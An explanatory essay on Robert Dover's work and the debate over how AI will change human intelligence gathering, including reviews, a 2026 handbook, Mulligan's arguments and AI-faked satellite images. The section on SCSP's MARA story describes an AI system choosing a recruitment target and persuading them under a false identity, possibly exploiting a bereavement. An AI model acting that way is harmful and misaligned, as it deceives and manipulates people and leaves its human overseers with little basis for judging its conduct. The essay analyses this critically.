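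In passages that Alexander picked out, Dover warns readers that the capabilities they support against accepted enemies can also be used against less obviously hostile political movements. He adds that "the ability to monitor and counter those investigating government activities has increased". Beth Whittaker, an analyst who reviewed the book in 2024, noted that Britain's Public Order Act had been criticised for giving the police excessive powers over demonstrations and weakening the right to protest. The Act concerns policing, but it makes Dover's worry more concrete because protesters often organise in public, where they are easy to follow.

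These warnings do not amount to a safeguard. The closest thing to a safeguard in his earlier work is the oversight by Parliament and the courts that he wanted after the Snowden leaks. A new agency would also have to be selective about what it collects, or the volume would overwhelm it, as he thought it had overwhelmed the domestic agencies.

### Reviews of the book

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, reviewed the book twice in June 2023. Alexander listed two errors. The first is a matter of terminology, since Dover called Kim Philby a "double agent" although Philby had worked for the Soviet Union throughout his career in British intelligence. Dover also mistakenly named Richard Grenell, rather than John Ratcliffe, as President Trump's last director of national intelligence. Alexander doubted Dover's claim that Hollywood had helped the Bush administration push for tougher anti-terrorism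 laws, and found the prose needlessly complex.

He still thought the book worth the effort for readers who knew the subject. He found Dover "uncomfortably credible" on how events such as the Iraq wars had soured the public on experts and widened the gap between elites and everyone else. He also thought Dover's distance from the intelligence trade helped him see wider social changes. That distance is hard to reconcile with Leicester's account, in which Dover was training intelligence officers and advising NATO while he worked on these subjects.

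Peake (2023), in *Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf*, was much harsher. He called the prose "impenetrable", said he was surprised anyone had published the book, and found too little evidence for its claim that the internet had disrupted government intelligence. The publisher, however, quotes praise from the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, which called the book "an excellent reference point", and from Goodman, who predicted it would become a classic but is hardly impartial about Dover's work.

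Peake also objected that Dover seemed to think open sources were new to the profession. History supports Peake on this point. The United States set up a service to monitor Axis broadcasts in 1941, and Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025) argue in *The rise of open-source intelligence* that OSINT evolved from traditional practice and was not a revolution. But Dover knew at least some of that history, because in the notes to his 2020 article he credited Arthur Hulnick with identifying one of the problems of open-source work nearly twenty years earlier.

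## AI, open sources and human intelligence

Dover wrote briefly about AI at the end of his 2022 book. He returned to the subject in November 2026, in an article written with two HUMINT specialists for the blog of the publisher Edward Elgar. They were Jordan Nunan, who teaches at the University of Northampton, and Ian Stanier, who teaches at the University of Buckingham. The article introduces *A Handbook on Human Intelligence for Practitioners* (2026), which the three edited. Stanier evidently wrote at least the part that refers to the editors as "Robert Dover, Jordan Nunan and I", but it is safest to treat the article's views as joint ones.

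Stanier, Nunan and Dover (2026), in *Human Intelligence*, accept that technology can show much about what people are doing. They think it may be less effective at explaining why they do it, what they intend to do next or how that might change, and that human sources can help fill the gap. They have no doubt that AI will reshape HUMINT, and they expect it to bring new vulnerabilities as well as new opportunities, but they think professional judgement and an understanding of human relationships will be no less important.

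These claims are cautious, and the editors do not predict which parts of the job will be done by software. Dover does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), loss of human control over AI, or regulation of the most advanced models.

The main idea is older than today's AI. In *'The More Things Change'*, a chapter in the Palgrave handbook that Dover co-edited, Gioe (2017) wrote that no amount of online contact could replace the close bond between an intelligence officer and an agent. Metreweli (2025), the head of MI6, took a similar view in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, promising to use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills". People who run agents, or train others to run them, have an interest in this conclusion, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

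### A handbook for practitioners

The handbook covers the law, ethics and psychology of human intelligence (HUMINT), the practical difficulties of collecting it and managing sources, and how practice differs between countries. Its last theme is the future of HUMINT in a more technological world. The contributors are academics and experienced practitioners, and the publisher summarises their view of that future as integrating technology while keeping the human elements.

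Much of the HUMINT the editors have in mind is police work. In a 2020 study summarised by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Nunan, Stanier and their colleagues asked police source handlers how they question informants. The handlers saw many similarities between debriefing an informant and interviewing a witness or suspect, which suggested that research on interviews could improve debriefings too. They also wanted more training. The handbook is based on a similar idea, that evidence can improve a craft officers have mostly learned from one another.

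The editors relied on material already in the public domain and tried to leave out anything that might help criminals or hostile states identify sources. Using only open sources for a book about secret ones fits Dover's earlier argument. It also means practitioners will know of cases, including failures, that the contributors could not discuss.

### How much oversight

According to CREST's *Developing an evidenced based approach to enhance recall of intelligence*, Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines a covert human intelligence source partly as someone who establishes or maintains a personal or other relationship for a covert purpose. The other person does not know about that purpose and so cannot complain, which is a strong reason for independent checks.

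Stanier and his co-editors call independent oversight essential but warn against disproportionate regulation and oversight that gradually expands beyond its remit, because these can divert resources from operations and leave the public less safe. They give no example of a rule that has done so. Part of the difficulty, they acknowledge, is that successful intelligence work is often invisible. The public hears about an undercover officer's misconduct but not about the crime an informant helped to prevent. That may well make criticism of HUMINT one-sided, but it also means outsiders have to take the benefits largely on trust.

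The warning is in slight tension with Dover's complaint, after the Snowden leaks, that the official overseers had failed to raise mass surveillance at all. The two positions are compatible, since a system can burden officers with paperwork and still miss the most important abuse. But the remedy would then be better oversight, which would not obviously be lighter. The handbook's contributors also advocate a code of ethics, which could guide officers where the law is vague but would not give the person on the other side of the relationship anyone to appeal to.

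### Motives and intentions

Satellite photographs cannot show what a government intends, but other technology sometimes can. If the minister in the submarine example discusses the order with the shipyard by telephone, a signals agency can learn the plan without an informant. Technology can reveal many intentions this way, but it does badly with those that nobody has put into words near a device.

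In 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, made the much stronger claim in *The Digital Case Officer* that only human sources can reliably reveal an adversary's intent. The report gives good examples: leaders of authoritarian states and terrorist groups who avoid electronic communication, and decisions that people make face to face. Yet it also describes AI systems that judge people's motives from their online activity, inferring whether someone is in debt, resents an employer or has doubts about a government's policies.

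Both statements could be true, but of different people. A frustrated researcher who posts on message boards leaves far more evidence of motive than a general who never carries a phone. The editors' claim that technology "may be less effective" allows for this difference, but SCSP's "only" does not.

Informants have limits too. An official in a defence ministry can report what the minister said on Tuesday, but the minister may think differently by Friday. But an officer can go back to a human source and ask another question. SCSP adds that sources sometimes raise matters analysts had not thought to ask about, information that is harder to get from an intercepted call.

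### Why AI might make spies more valuable

Thomas Mulligan, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, part of that time as a case officer, recruiting and handling agents. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human intelligence (HUMINT) more important.

Mulligan's first reason is economic. Only countries that could reach space once had satellite imagery, but now anyone can order it. He expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection similarly cheap. Once every government has good technical intelligence, it gives none of them much advantage, and a well-placed agent becomes more valuable by comparison. He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models beat those who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models, and the small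 remaining edge increasingly comes from instinct.

Mulligan next considers disinformation. Suppose a country uses AI to make ten fake telephone calls for every real call worth intercepting. If a foreign agency cannot tell them apart, any given call has a one in eleven chance of being genuine. An agent inside the government may know that a call took place, even without knowing what was said, and so can help the agency sort the real calls from the fakes. Mulligan also thinks that people will have less reason to trust electronic messages, which would bring back old methods such as the dead drop, where an agent leaves material in a hidden place for an officer to collect.

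He considers these arguments largely independent, but he seems to overstate their independence. The arguments about fake calls and untrustworthy messages both depend heavily on fakes remaining hard to detect, so a reliable way of authenticating recordings would weaken both.

The economic argument has a different gap. An agent's information may be worth more, but a government also has to consider what the agent costs, and Mulligan himself explains why that cost is rising. Cameras outside an officer's home and at railway stations record every journey, and AI can search the recordings for odd patterns without a team of watchers. He imagines an officer who leaves a memory card in the street, glued inside a paper cup. If the officer sets the cup down carefully to keep the card in place, software may flag that as an unusual way to treat litter. HUMINT could therefore become more valuable while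 governments get less of it, an outcome Mulligan accepts.

Governments want to know about AI research, and Mulligan thinks an officer might hear about chip-making equipment or a new model's performance without realising that it mattered. He therefore wants all case officers to have basic training in AI. He also expects that some people who work on AI will worry more about the technology's dangers than about rivalry between states, and that recruiters will have to address that concern.

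### A machine as case officer

SCSP's report concentrates on what AI could do inside HUMINT. It begins with a story written by a language model and set in 2028. In the story, an AI system called MARA picks out a researcher in a foreign ministry, partly from anonymous posts about research ethics and signs of professional frustration. With an officer's permission, it contacts the researcher on a technical message board under a false identity, and the two exchange messages for about a week. When the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch, the human officer takes over and arranges a meeting, posing as a corporate recruiter.

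The story is fiction, but the report treats most of its steps as feasible within one to three years. The report draws on workshops with intelligence officials, lawyers and people from the AI industry, and says one system could hold hundreds of such conversations at once. Mulligan proposes a smaller role for AI. He suggests that officers rehearse an approach with a secure language model, as they might with a colleague, and that an AI system handle first contact with strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. He also reports that the best models already rival people at persuasion in some limited settings.

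All this challenges the idea that the human bond will remain central. SCSP says that an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray a country, but it also describes software building trust for months before an officer appears. To keep people responsible, it proposes "meaningful human control", under which an accountable person makes the final decision to recruit a source, assign them a task or take a serious risk. In the MARA story, an officer approves the first contact and conducts the meeting. By the time of the meeting, however, the software has chosen the target and done much of the persuading, and the officer may have little basis for judging whether it did so fairly. SCSP recognises part of this problem, warning that a system might exploit a bereavement because that worked best, and that an agent who discovered that the trusted friend was a machine might stop co-operating.

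People can therefore stay formally in charge while having less and less to decide. The joint article does not address this possibility, which is a harder test of its position than whether machines can replace officers outright.

The same methods also threaten the people who guard secrets. In *Selected Aspects of Intelligence Services' Recruitment of Sources in Online Environments*, Liber (2026) argues that online recruitment matters more as social life moves onto the internet, and that the main defence is to teach likely targets how intelligence services approach them.

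Mulligan and SCSP disagree most clearly about traditional tradecraft. SCSP thinks surveillance is making the classic methods too risky, and in some places nearly impossible. Officers used to take long, winding routes to meetings to check for followers, but now cameras may film the whole route, and switching off a phone can itself attract attention. Mulligan thinks the old methods will survive if officers perform them well and remain unidentified, because a security service can investigate every cup that a suspected spy drops but can't do the same for everyone. Much therefore depends on whether officers can keep a false identity. SCSP has the stronger argument on this point, because stored photographs and records may expose someone years later.

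### Agents who invent their reports

Human sources can also use AI to deceive. An agent could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and earlier reports, and ask it for plausible new intelligence. Mulligan notes that forging convincing documents and photographs used to require an intelligence agency's help. Dover has written about "Curveball", whose false claims about Iraqi weapons did great damage without such tools.

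AI may help to catch fabricators, but probably less than the headline figures suggest. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and he expects it to do worse in the field. Even if a test were 98 percent accurate for both liars and honest people, it would produce many false accusations. If 10 of a service's 1,000 agents were lying, the test would catch nearly all 10 but also accuse about 20 honest agents, so about two-thirds of the accused would be innocent.

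*HUMINT* (2026), a preprint on new technology in the field, raises the further problem that people confuse the reliability of a source with the credibility of the information. A perfect lie detector would still pass an honest agent who believed a forged document.

### Faked satellite images in the Iran war

During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X. They supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post had more than 950,000 views by late March.

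*Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, established that the site was actually a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. The "after" picture was AI-generated, and buildings in it had changed shape. But Iran had attacked the base, and genuine images from two satellite companies showed damage there.

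An analyst who believed the post would have put the strike in the wrong country and misjudged the damage, and one who spotted the fake and concluded there had been no attack would also have been wrong. The handbook's editors do not discuss such images, but the case matters for anyone who, like Dover, wants governments to rely more on open sources. It supports part of Mulligan's argument about disinformation, although the investigators exposed this fake with other open material and did not need a spy.

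They did need genuine pictures for comparison, and those were becoming harder to get. Satellite companies had restricted high-resolution images of the region, partly to prevent their use in military targeting. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) cites Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual investigations at *The Guardian*, as saying that the restrictions were significantly delaying verification. A small open-source team working from social media usually does not know where its images came from, whereas a government that buys them directly from a satellite company does. Most phones and platforms do not yet attach or display a record of an image's origin.

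Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". After a US strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, some Iranian opposition and diaspora accounts claimed that authentic pictures of the victims were AI-generated. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said the fakes had slowed his team's work but had not changed its methods.

Many of the specialists who spoke to the Reuters Institute still thought the best defence was to be on the ground and talk to trusted sources. Someone in Bahrain who had seen the damage, and not just the post, could have confirmed the strike on the base without a satellite image.
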